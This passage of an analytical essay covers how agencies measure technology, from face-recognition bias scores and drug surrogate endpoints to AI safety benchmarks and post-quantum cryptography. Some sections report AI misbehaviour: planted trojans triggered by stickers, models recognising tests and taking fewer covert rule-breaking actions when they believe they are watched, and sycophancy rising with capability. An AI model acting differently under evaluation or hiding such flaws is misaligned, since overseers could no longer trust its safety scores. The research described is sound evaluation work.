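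NIST then needed a single figure for comparing vendors. Its leading candidate in 2022 divided the worst-affected group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. (The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product.) A score of 1 means every group has the same rate. In the invented example below, the first three columns show false matches per million comparisons.

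| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Geometric mean | Worst group ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Algorithm B | 1 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 21.5 |

B makes fewer mistakes for everyone but gets the worse score. A vendor could improve its score by making more mistakes for the group it already serves best. The ratio also can't be calculated if one group has no errors, since the geometric mean is then zero. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* says the company is one of three in the top 25 with no false matches in its best-performing group.

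In the scores vendors received in July 2022, the ratio for false negatives was almost always between 1 and 2, while the ratio for false positives ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The gap NIST had found in 2019 was clearly still there. It is hard to tell whether it had narrowed, because the 2019 figures compared groups with one another and the 2022 figures compared the worst group with an average.

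Vendors started to compete on fairness. In September 2022 Idemia advertised its new algorithm as the fairest of the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Paravision now says that its worst-affected group has a false match rate of 0.086 per cent, and that the worst vendor in the top 25 has a rate more than 24 times higher, which would be about 2 per cent. Some of this advertising is selective. Corsight announced equal false match rates for Black and white men and women, but Biometric Update reported that its worst rate across all the groups NIST tested was more than 20 times the mean.

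The measure probably gave companies a reason to work on a problem that buyers hadn't been able to see, though better cameras, data and methods would have removed some errors anyway. NIST has continued this work. Its *FRTE Demographics* page has a table of vendors' results, last updated in March 2025, with summary measures still labelled as drafts. In December 2025 the agency updated *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to a separate leaderboard for database searches. A shared test can therefore start to reward other qualities over time, if the examiner has data on them and is willing to publish results that participants may dislike.

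### Small changes to an input

Security researchers had no natural equivalent of the word error rate, so they adopted a mathematical one. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photo too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers soon agreed on a definition of resistance to such changes. A classifier f is *robust* at an input x with correct label y if

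f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make. In the most common version, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which the condition holds.

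The definition is precise and needs no human judges, because a change that small should never alter the right answer. But checking whether a model meets it is hard, because even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each of which can take any of 17 values, so there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes. Researchers can sometimes prove that none of them fools the model, but usually they run an attack program and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A poor attack therefore makes a defence look strong. When Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences in 2018, they broke six completely and one partly, mostly by improving the attacks.

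Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google raised a more basic objection in the same year. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep the changes imperceptible and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a spammer can rewrite the whole message. Researchers used the limit ε because it made the problem well defined, but real attackers don't have to stay within it.

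Limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 leaves out some changes that people can't see. Shifting a photo of a striped shirt one pixel to the left is invisible, but values at the edge of each stripe may jump from 0 to 255. A model could have perfect robust accuracy under this limit and still fail on the shifted photo.

Defenders of the definition reply that a model that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so tiny changes are a sensible place to start. This is a good argument for taking a low score seriously, but it gives much less reason to trust a high one, because training a model to resist one kind of change often does little against another. Researchers still spent years raising robust accuracy on the same few image datasets, probably because the scores were so easy to compare.

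In 2019 DARPA tried to widen research to cover more kinds of attack with a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), because existing defences stopped the attacks their designers had planned for but remained vulnerable to others. GARD funded theory, broader defences and a test bed with more realistic attacks, such as printed patches that someone could place in front of a camera. It produced useful shared tools, including the Armory test bed, but no general defence. DARPA's next programme on the subject, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks AI systems intended for the battlefield, which suggests that the agency did not think it could judge from laboratory scores how such systems would hold up in use.

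IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied a different attack, the *trojan*, in its TrojAI programme. A trojan is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model during training so that a particular trigger makes it misbehave. For example, an image classifier might read every road sign correctly until it sees one with a yellow sticker. NIST trained large numbers of models, planted trojans in some of them, and held some models back to score the detectors that research teams submitted. Over successive rounds, the tests moved from image classifiers to other systems, including language models.

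TrojAI's final report describes two main ways to find a trojan. Researchers can look for telltale patterns in a model's weights, or they can search for a trigger, a small change that pushes many different inputs to the same wrong answer. Ordinary models also have such triggers by accident, which complicated the search. A detector that finds one of these "natural" trojans has found a real weakness, but not sabotage. The programme concluded that it had established the basic detection methods and that important problems remained unsolved. Its scores depended on trojans that the examiners had made, much as DARPA's software contest depended on planted flaws, and a real attacker may hide trojans differently.

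### NIST tries again in 2026

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, with testing due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. The evaluation opened with three tests. In each, a model receives text and images and answers in text, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

| Subject | What the test is a first step towards | Trials | Score |
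|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Tuning tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Checking genetic variants for reference datasets | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Spotting emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

Companies, universities and others can submit models, and organisations with unpublished data can offer new tests. NIST hopes to have hundreds eventually. It started with results from a single example model, so it was too early to see any effect on the field.

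NIST (2026) explains in its road map for the programme that it withholds the test data to stop developers from training on them and to let owners of sensitive data allow a test without publishing their data. This should prevent the worst of what happened with Switchboard, where developers trained on the voices in the test and tuned their systems on the test itself. It also addresses part of Hardt's worry about models trained on internet text, as long as nothing closely resembling the test is already online.

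The planned publication of each score's uncertainty should help with another long-standing problem, which is that people treat tiny leads as meaningful. If a model gets 10 per cent of the 10,000 genome trials wrong, and the trials are independent, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way. An error rate of 9.8 per cent would not be enough to show that a rival model was better.

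But secrecy has drawbacks. DARPA withheld the final test but gave every team training and practice data, and Liberman credits much of the progress in speech to researchers who could score themselves every hour. AITE measures developers' models but gives developers much less to practise on, so it may be better at comparing models than at drawing researchers to a problem. Outsiders also can't check the questions for mistakes or missing groups, and have to rely on NIST to do it. A developer that submits many versions can still learn something from the scores without seeing the questions.

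Withholding data does not fix what a score leaves out. For example, a detection cost is usually a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms, and the choice of weights can change the ranking, as in DARPA's software contest. Another limit, according to NIST's *FAQs* page, is that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible once there are many tests.

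An old fault could most easily return in the choice of tests. In the early phases, NIST will select datasets partly for their expected impact and partly for how easy they are to add. That is reasonable for a new programme with limited staff, but a test of whether a model deceives its users is harder to add than a set of images with known answers. None of the first three tests measures whether an AI system is safe. If NIST keeps giving ease the same weight, it could reach several hundred tests with very few of them measuring safety.

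## Checking that the measured property tracks harm

A test that officials chose because it was easy to run may still predict harm well, but the only way to find out is to compare its results with what later happens to people. Medical researchers have decades of experience with such comparisons, because drug companies and regulators often rely on *surrogate endpoints*, quick measurements such as tumour size that they accept in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. AI safety researchers have barely started making these comparisons, though some have worked out partial checks.

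### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin too early in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s doctors knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that some drugs suppressed the beats. The FDA approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Many doctors also gave such drugs to heart attack survivors, expecting that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths.

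The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that expectation. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only patients whose extra beats fell sharply entered the main comparison. By the surrogate measure, the treatment had already worked for all of them. The trial then randomly assigned 755 of them to a drug (encainide or flecainide) and 743 to a placebo.

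The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and Debra Echt and colleagues published the final counts in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 people on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 (3.5 per cent) on the placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 people in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group, so the drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. The organisers went on to test a third drug, and stopped that trial early too because more patients were dying on the drug.

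The extra beats were a warning sign, since patients who had more of them died more often. But suppressing them didn't remove the danger. A sign can predict death without causing it, as grey hair does.

European bodies that decide which treatments to pay for have guidelines on this problem. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement* reviews those guidelines and reports that assessors judge a surrogate on three levels of evidence. The weakest is a plausible biological explanation. The next is observational evidence that the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. Before CAST, doctors had only the two weaker levels of evidence for extra heartbeats, but treated them as if they were evidence from randomised trials.

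Philosophers disagree about why doctors made this mistake. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two accounts. The standard one, which it takes from Jeremy Howick, is that the case shows doctors should trust statistics over reasoning about how the body works. Bennett Holman argues instead that it is a case of massive sponsorship bias, because drug companies' financial interests influenced the evidence. Both may be right, but if Holman is, a regulator should be most careful with a measure when the evidence for it comes from companies whose products do well on it.

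People can also read too much into a failed surrogate. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that CAST justified a warning for patients with a previous heart attack and weakened hearts, but that doctors extended the warning to heart conditions the trial had not covered.

### How an accepted measure moves research money

When a regulator accepts a quick measure, companies can finish trials sooner, and this changes which treatments they study. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams estimated the size of this effect in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015).

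A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. Budish, Roin and Williams compare two prostate cancer trials. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, and took three years. The other enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, and took 18 years because most of them lived for many years. A patent filed at the start of each trial would have left 17 years of protected sales after the first and two after the second. A company paid for the short trial, and the long one was publicly funded.

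To see whether this was a general pattern, they grouped cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011 by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. They used five-year survival rates to estimate how long trials would have to run. Groups with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 8.7 per cent fewer trials, and the decline was steeper for privately funded trials than publicly funded ones.

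That alone doesn't prove long trials deter companies. Patients who are likely to survive may simply have less need for a new drug. So Budish, Roin and Williams looked separately at leukaemia and other blood cancers, where the FDA has long accepted surrogate measures based on blood counts and bone marrow samples. Companies testing drugs for these cancers don't have to wait for patients to die, and among them longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. This is good evidence that the wait for survival data was the obstacle, although blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as being easier to sample.

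They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long trials, assuming additional research would have been about as productive as past research. They also found that all six products the FDA had approved for preventing cancer had relied either on surrogate endpoints or on publicly funded trials. Prevention trials are the slowest because researchers have to wait for healthy people to fall ill. Without surrogate endpoints, private companies would probably not have done most of this work.

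Quick measures can therefore attract valuable research, contrary to what critics of regulators' demand would expect. But the argument works only if the measure is good, and many of those used in cancer research are doubtful. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* cites a review of cancer drugs that regulators approved on surrogate endpoints between 2008 and 2012. Researchers later tested 23 of these drugs against outcomes such as survival, and found that five helped patients live longer. That is a poor record, even though some of the other 18 may also work, since patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which hides its benefit.

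Since the mid-1990s, regulators in the US and Europe have allowed companies to test some new cancer drugs against unvalidated surrogates, according to *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*. *Cancer medicines* argues that private companies now set the research agenda, and that the measures offering the fastest route to market dominate "whether valid or not". *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that only about a third of trials in these cancers use survival as their main outcome. The share is half in lung cancer and 12 per cent in breast cancer, where patients usually live much longer. Budish, Roin and Williams would predict roughly this pattern. Successful lung cancer trials are also more likely than successful trials in the other two cancers to show a substantial benefit to patients.

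Both the optimists and the critics conclude that companies follow the accepted measure. Public bodies can therefore help most by funding research into whether that measure tracks harm. No single company wants to fund this research, because its rivals could use the results too and the company might not like them. The FDA has a formal process for qualifying biomarkers, but a qualified measure can still be unreliable if the evidence behind it is weak.

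### One chemical, two sets of measurements

Toxicology provided an unusually direct test of the charge that regulators prefer measurable but shallow properties. Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans, weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. For years, laboratories that followed official testing guidelines found little harm at the doses people normally encounter, while many university scientists reported effects on the brain, the prostate and other organs. The two groups used different animals, doses and methods, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflicting results.

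In 2012 the FDA and the US National Toxicology Program set up a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, to remove most of these differences. An FDA laboratory bred and dosed all the rats, using five doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, starting before birth. Some rats stopped receiving BPA at weaning and others continued for up to two years. The FDA's own team did a standard guideline study, weighing the rats, testing their blood and looking for tumours and damaged tissue. Fourteen university teams received animals or tissue from the same project, coded to hide which dose each rat had received. Each team measured what it specialised in, such as behaviour or the activity of particular genes.

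The two sides still interpret the results differently. In 2018 the guideline team reported minimal effects, and the FDA said that its initial review supported its view that authorised uses of BPA were safe. However, among rats that had stopped receiving BPA at weaning, mammary tumours were more common at the lowest dose than in untreated rats, but not at the higher doses. The FDA's scientists doubted that BPA had caused the increase, because they expected a real effect to grow with the dose. Jerrold Heindel and colleagues, who combined eight of the university studies in 2020, reported effects in several organs, many of them at the lowest dose. They argued that hormones can act at very small doses and have different effects at large ones, so requiring effects to grow with the dose means dismissing real findings.

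Each side has a fair statistical criticism of the other. University teams measured many things, which makes false alarms likely. If a team compares five doses with a control group, in both sexes, on 20 measures, it makes 200 comparisons. Even if BPA did nothing, about ten of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Guideline studies, on the other hand, can easily miss real effects. With 50 rats in each group, if BPA raised the rate of a tumour from 2 per cent to 8 per cent, a standard two-sided test would miss the increase about nine times in ten, even though a fourfold rise in cancer would matter a great deal to the public.

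The teams also disagreed about what counts as harm, which more data could not settle. A tumour is plainly harmful, but counting tumours does not detect anxiety or slower learning. A change in gene activity is a more sensitive sign, but it may never lead to disease. The teams had agreed in advance on the rats and the doses, but not on which results would show that BPA was dangerous.

This dispute came back in Europe in 2023, when the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake of BPA it considered safe by a factor of 20,000, relying mainly on a change in the immune cells of mice. The European Medicines Agency objected, partly because nobody had shown that this change leads to disease in people. The EU still banned BPA from most food packaging the following year. On this evidence, the critics are right that a regulator's standard methods can miss things, but academic measures can also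 be surrogates with an unproven connection to harm.

### Do safety scores simply follow ability?

AI researchers seldom have an outcome as clear as a death to compare with a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore made a narrower check, asking whether a safety benchmark measures anything about a model that ordinary tests of ability don't. They call it "safetywashing" to pass off an increase in general ability as progress on safety.

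They began with 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then combined the 12 into one number for each model:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test, and so on. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights w so that the combined number varies as much as possible between models. That one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the 12 tests, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

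Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −100 per cent means the order is reversed. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. As an example of a high correlation, the ability tests averaged 67.5 per cent with one another.

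| Benchmark | What people use it to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising AI that is smarter than people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Fair decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
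| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Scores on the first four correlated with ability at least as strongly as the ability tests correlated with each other, and the amount of computing used in training predicted the scores about as well as ability did. A developer could therefore raise all four scores by training a larger model and call the result safety research. In contrast, the more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a researcher who reduces sycophancy is working on a problem that ordinary progress was making worse.

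Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to correlate with models' ability while scores on benchmarks of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without calculating the correlation. For example, they used two methods to score calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, on the same language test. One score had a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy, and the other, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation.

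In this simplified example, the Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Model A is right 90 per cent of the time but always states 80 per cent confidence, so its score is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. Model B is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is much worse, at 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A scores better because it is right more often, even though it is less well calibrated. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two equally accurate versions of one model, but an agency that used it to compare different developers' models would mostly be measuring ability.

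Even a clear warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent misuse. BBQ, a widely used bias test, has a set of questions whose context makes the answer plain, which its creators included as a comparison. Google DeepMind reported scores on these questions as a safety measure, although they had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, random numbers would also have a low correlation. Their sample also had only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 40 per cent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to nearly 70 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the models were closely related. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

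There is also a case for keeping some benchmarks that track ability. A model that knows more medicine may well give safer advice, so a hospital choosing between models has good reason to look at a score that tracks both knowledge and harm. The same score is a bad target for public research money, because companies will raise it anyway for commercial reasons. An agency should therefore worry more about the correlation with ability when it is deciding what research to fund than when it is comparing models for use.

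### Tests with unclear subjects

A more basic fault of many AI benchmarks is that nobody has clearly said what they measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but lacked a clear and agreed definition of it. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

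Government bodies have started to address this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for making evaluations valid were only beginning to emerge. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft treats automated benchmarks as most suitable for structured, stable tasks with answers a computer can check, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. That leaves out several risks on UK AISI's agenda, including manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots. In a separate list of open research questions, NIST noted that many evaluations lack a relevant human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a score is alarming or ordinary.

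Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents evidence about the reliability of AI agents. An average score can obscure how reliable a model is. A model that scores 90 per cent might always fail the same tenth of the tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, or it might fail any task one time in ten, in which case a user can't safely rely on it for anything important.

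AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, a problem toxicologists don't have with rats. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Newer models may well be better at this.

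Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI found in 2025 that recognising a test affects how models behave. Their researchers had trained models to take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and noticed that the models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models took covert actions less often when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more often when they altered it to remove the belief.

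This can improve a safety score without making the model any safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates but recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate almost halves, to 1.45 per cent, although the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks. Nobody here has trained the model on the test, as the developer did in the earlier example of gaming, and keeping the questions secret would not help if the model can recognise a test by their style.

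### Two government-prompted measures

The US government has encouraged two very different ways of measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, is a set of questions that models answer. In an *uplift study*, some people get an AI system and others don't, and researchers compare how well the two groups do a task.

DualChem is quick and broad. FedScoop reports that Scale ran the test's 600 questions on about 30 models, which were right about half the time on average, and that the best model scored about 67 per cent. With that many questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points, so the gap between the average and the best is real. The test needs no volunteers or laboratory, and Scale can repeat it whenever a company releases a model.

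Its most useful finding about safeguards is that models usually answered a question even when they had identified harmful uses for it. Experts and models both rated how serious each question's potential for misuse was, and their ratings often differed. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Companies can act on this because it identifies a specific weakness in models' refusals.

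But Sehwag also said that Scale wanted to know how much uplift a novice gets from a model, and a test without novices can't measure that. A correct answer helps only someone who understands it, couldn't have found it elsewhere and has the skill and materials to use it. Accuracy on chemistry questions probably also rises with a model's general ability. Scale could easily check this by calculating the correlation that Ren and colleagues used, since it already has scores for slightly more models than they did.

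Accuracy is also an ambiguous measure of danger, because a higher score could mean more help for medicine or more help for poisoners. Suppose one model answers every question and is right 50 per cent of the time, while another could answer 67 per cent correctly but refuses half of the most dangerous questions. The second model answers about a third of those questions correctly, so it is safer in practice despite its greater knowledge. An agency would have to look at accuracy and refusals together, separately for high-risk and low-risk questions.

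An uplift study is closer to the outcome that officials care about, and it can include the comparison with ordinary internet search that DualChem lacks. CAISSI published a draft guide to such studies, SP 2400-801, in November 2026, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

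Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running these studies, and describe serious difficulties in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence differ. They have to choose one route to the harm to study, and a reassuring result on that route does not rule out the others. People in the comparison group sometimes cheat by using AI, which is much easier to get hold of than a trial drug. Participants always know whether they have an AI system, so some of the effect may come from their expectations. The company may also update the model halfway through. One researcher found that the same model had started refusing more requests.

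These problems have partial remedies. Organisers can lend volunteers laptops that block AI websites, or promise not to penalise anyone who later admits to cheating, so that they know whose results to exclude. Developers could keep a fixed version of the model available until a study ends. The cost of recruiting people is harder to overcome. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or about 55 in each group if the groups were equal. If 20 per cent of people succeed without AI, a study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises the success rate to about 44 per cent. A smaller rise could still be seriously dangerous, and most such studies would miss it.

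An uplift result also goes out of date. In the laboratory trial with 153 people, those with mid-2025 models did no better than those with only the internet. Many observers had expected this, because laboratory work depends on practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so missing know-how was not the only obstacle. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate, so the original trial was good evidence about the models it used but not proof that AI can't help novices.

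Their reanalysis also suggests a way to combine the two kinds of measure. Repeating the whole trial for every new model is impractical, as one interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues, but researchers can put the volunteers' old questions to a new model and check its advice. The quality of the advice is only a surrogate for success in the laboratory, but it is a better one than a written exam because the questions come from people who were attempting the work. An occasional full trial can show whether better advice still predicts success in the laboratory.

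For now, DualChem is better for noticing that a new model deserves attention and for finding safeguards that don't work. Holding back or approving a model on its DualChem accuracy score alone would be a mistake. A well-run uplift study can support holding a model back if it finds a large effect. If it finds none, it gives much weaker grounds for reassurance, especially about later models or more determined people.

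### A procedure for checking a measure

An agency could run four checks on any safety measure. The first two require data from several models, and the last two require a commitment to continue funding after the measure is published.

1. **Correlate it with outcomes.** The agency should write down in advance which outcomes would count as harm, since the BPA teams did not. For common harms it can use incident reports or follow up users. For rare catastrophes it will have to use the nearest thing available, such as the results of uplift studies. After CAST, it should also look at changes and not only at levels. If developers raise a model's score, the harm should fall in that model. A pattern in which high-scoring models happen to be safer is only the second of the three levels of evidence.

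2. **Control for capability.** The agency can ask how closely the safety score s follows the outcome h among models of equal capability c. The standard formula for this *partial correlation* is

   (r_sh − r_sc × r_hc) ÷ √[(1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_hc²)]

   where r_sh is the correlation between the score and the outcome, and so on. Suppose the safety score has a correlation of 0.6 with low harm, which looks respectable. If the score also has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has one of 0.7 with low harm, the partial correlation is 0.04 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.09. Almost everything the safety score revealed about harm was already in the capability score.

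3. **Retest with new material.** Fresh questions show whether a high score came from memory, which is one reason NIST withholds the data in its AI Technology Evaluation. The new material should also differ in kind, for example by including disguised requests as well as plain ones, and some of it should look as much like real use as possible so that models can't easily recognise it as a test.

4. **Retire it.** The agency should announce in advance what would make it drop the measure, such as a partial correlation near zero or a large gap between old and new questions. Otherwise companies that have spent money on the score will argue for keeping it. In 2011 the FDA revoked its approval of the drug Avastin for breast cancer, which it had granted because the drug delayed the growth of tumours, after further trials failed to confirm a worthwhile benefit. The FDA went on accepting delayed tumour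 growth as evidence for other cancer drugs.

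## Turning results into a standard people can use

A measure that tracks harm protects nobody until other people use it. To become a standard, it needs a stated purpose, a procedure that strangers can repeat with the same result, a pass mark or at least a rule about what to report, and someone who has to use it or wants to. The drink-driving limit has all of these. Police want impaired drivers off the road, breath-testing machines give much the same reading whoever operates them, most US states set the limit at 0.08 per cent alcohol in the blood, and drivers can lose their licence for exceeding it. Most AI safety tests have a procedure but few of the other requirements.

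### Replacing the internet's encryption

NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition is probably the clearest recent case of a public body asking a research question and getting a standard that people use. Websites, banks and phones rely on public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to check who signed software. The common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, are safe only while certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a very large number, stay hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later if one is built.

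In December 2016 NIST called for replacements. It defined five levels of security, each by comparison with an existing algorithm that cryptographers had studied for years. At the lowest level, breaking a new system had to be at least as hard as finding a 128-bit key for the AES cipher by trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Entrants had to publish a full description, working code and their own analysis of known attacks. NIST then posted the entries and invited everyone, including rival entrants, to try to break them.

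| Date | Stage | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Entries received | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted as complete | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 reserves |
| July 2022 | Chosen for standards | 4, with 4 others kept for more study |
| August 2024 | Standards published | 3 |

The main winner for agreeing on keys, now called ML-KEM, relies on a problem known as learning with errors. Someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes a table of random numbers A together with

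b = As + e (mod q)

where e is a list of small random errors and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, anyone could find s with the method that schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient way to do it, even on a quantum computer. ML-KEM uses a more compact version of the problem, with q = 3,329.

Researchers broke some entries within days of publication, but others lasted much longer. Rainbow, a digital signature system, was one of NIST's seven finalists when Ward Beullens, then at IBM, showed in February 2022 that a laptop could recover a secret key for one proposed version of Rainbow in about 53 hours.

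SIKE lasted even longer. Its underlying design had been public since 2011, and NIST had just moved it into an extra round of study in July 2022 when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE relied on a secret path between two elliptic curves, but users also had to publish some extra information about that path. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem to work out the path from that information.

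NIST had not chosen SIKE as a standard, so in one sense the process worked. But specialists had examined the design for eleven years without noticing that it could be broken using a theorem older than the design. Public attempts to break candidates remove bad ones, but they give weaker assurance about those that remain.

The contest depended on attacks being easy to verify, an advantage few research fields share. A successful attack produces the secret key, and anyone can check it by running the program, so referees do not have to weigh opinions and an unknown student can eliminate a famous team's entry. Making an AI model answer a forbidden question is a similarly clear result, but the developer usually patches that weakness and keeps the model on sale.

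### The charge that contests reward speed

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, criticised such contests in *Cryptographic Competitions* (2020). Designers and judges can measure speed precisely, but they can only estimate security from the failure of attacks so far. Once several entries look unbroken, speed tends to decide between them. Designers who expect this will trim the safety margin until the system barely resists known attacks. Large contests make the problem worse because the few people able to break these systems have to divide their time among dozens of entries.

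The contest that produced AES in 2000 fits this description fairly well. A cipher of this type scrambles data in repeated rounds, and more rounds make it slower but harder to break. Attackers had got through seven of the ten rounds that the winner, Rijndael, used with its shortest key, but only nine of the 32 rounds in its rival Serpent. NIST judged Serpent's security margin high and Rijndael's adequate, and chose Rijndael, which was much faster in software. NIST had judged that the table lookups in fast versions of Rijndael would not leak secrets through their timing, but in 2005 Bernstein recovered a key from a server by measuring how long it took to respond.

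The first reply is that speed is partly a security property. Site owners turn off a cipher that makes web pages slow to load, and even a weak cipher protects better than one that isn't used. NIST also set minimum security levels before it compared speeds, and nobody has come close to breaking the full AES in practice in 26 years of trying. SIKE doesn't fit the charge either, because it was among the slowest entries and was attractive for its very small keys.

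NIST also hedged by basing one of its standards on SPHINCS+, a signature system that is slow and produces very large signatures but relies only on well-understood hash functions. In 2025 it chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup in case ML-KEM fails. It passed over Classic McEliece, which is based on a 1978 design that has held up unusually well. But the smallest Classic McEliece public key is about 261,000 bytes, compared with 1,184 for the middle version of ML-KEM. Bernstein helped design both SPHINCS+ and Classic McEliece, so he had a stake in how much NIST valued caution.

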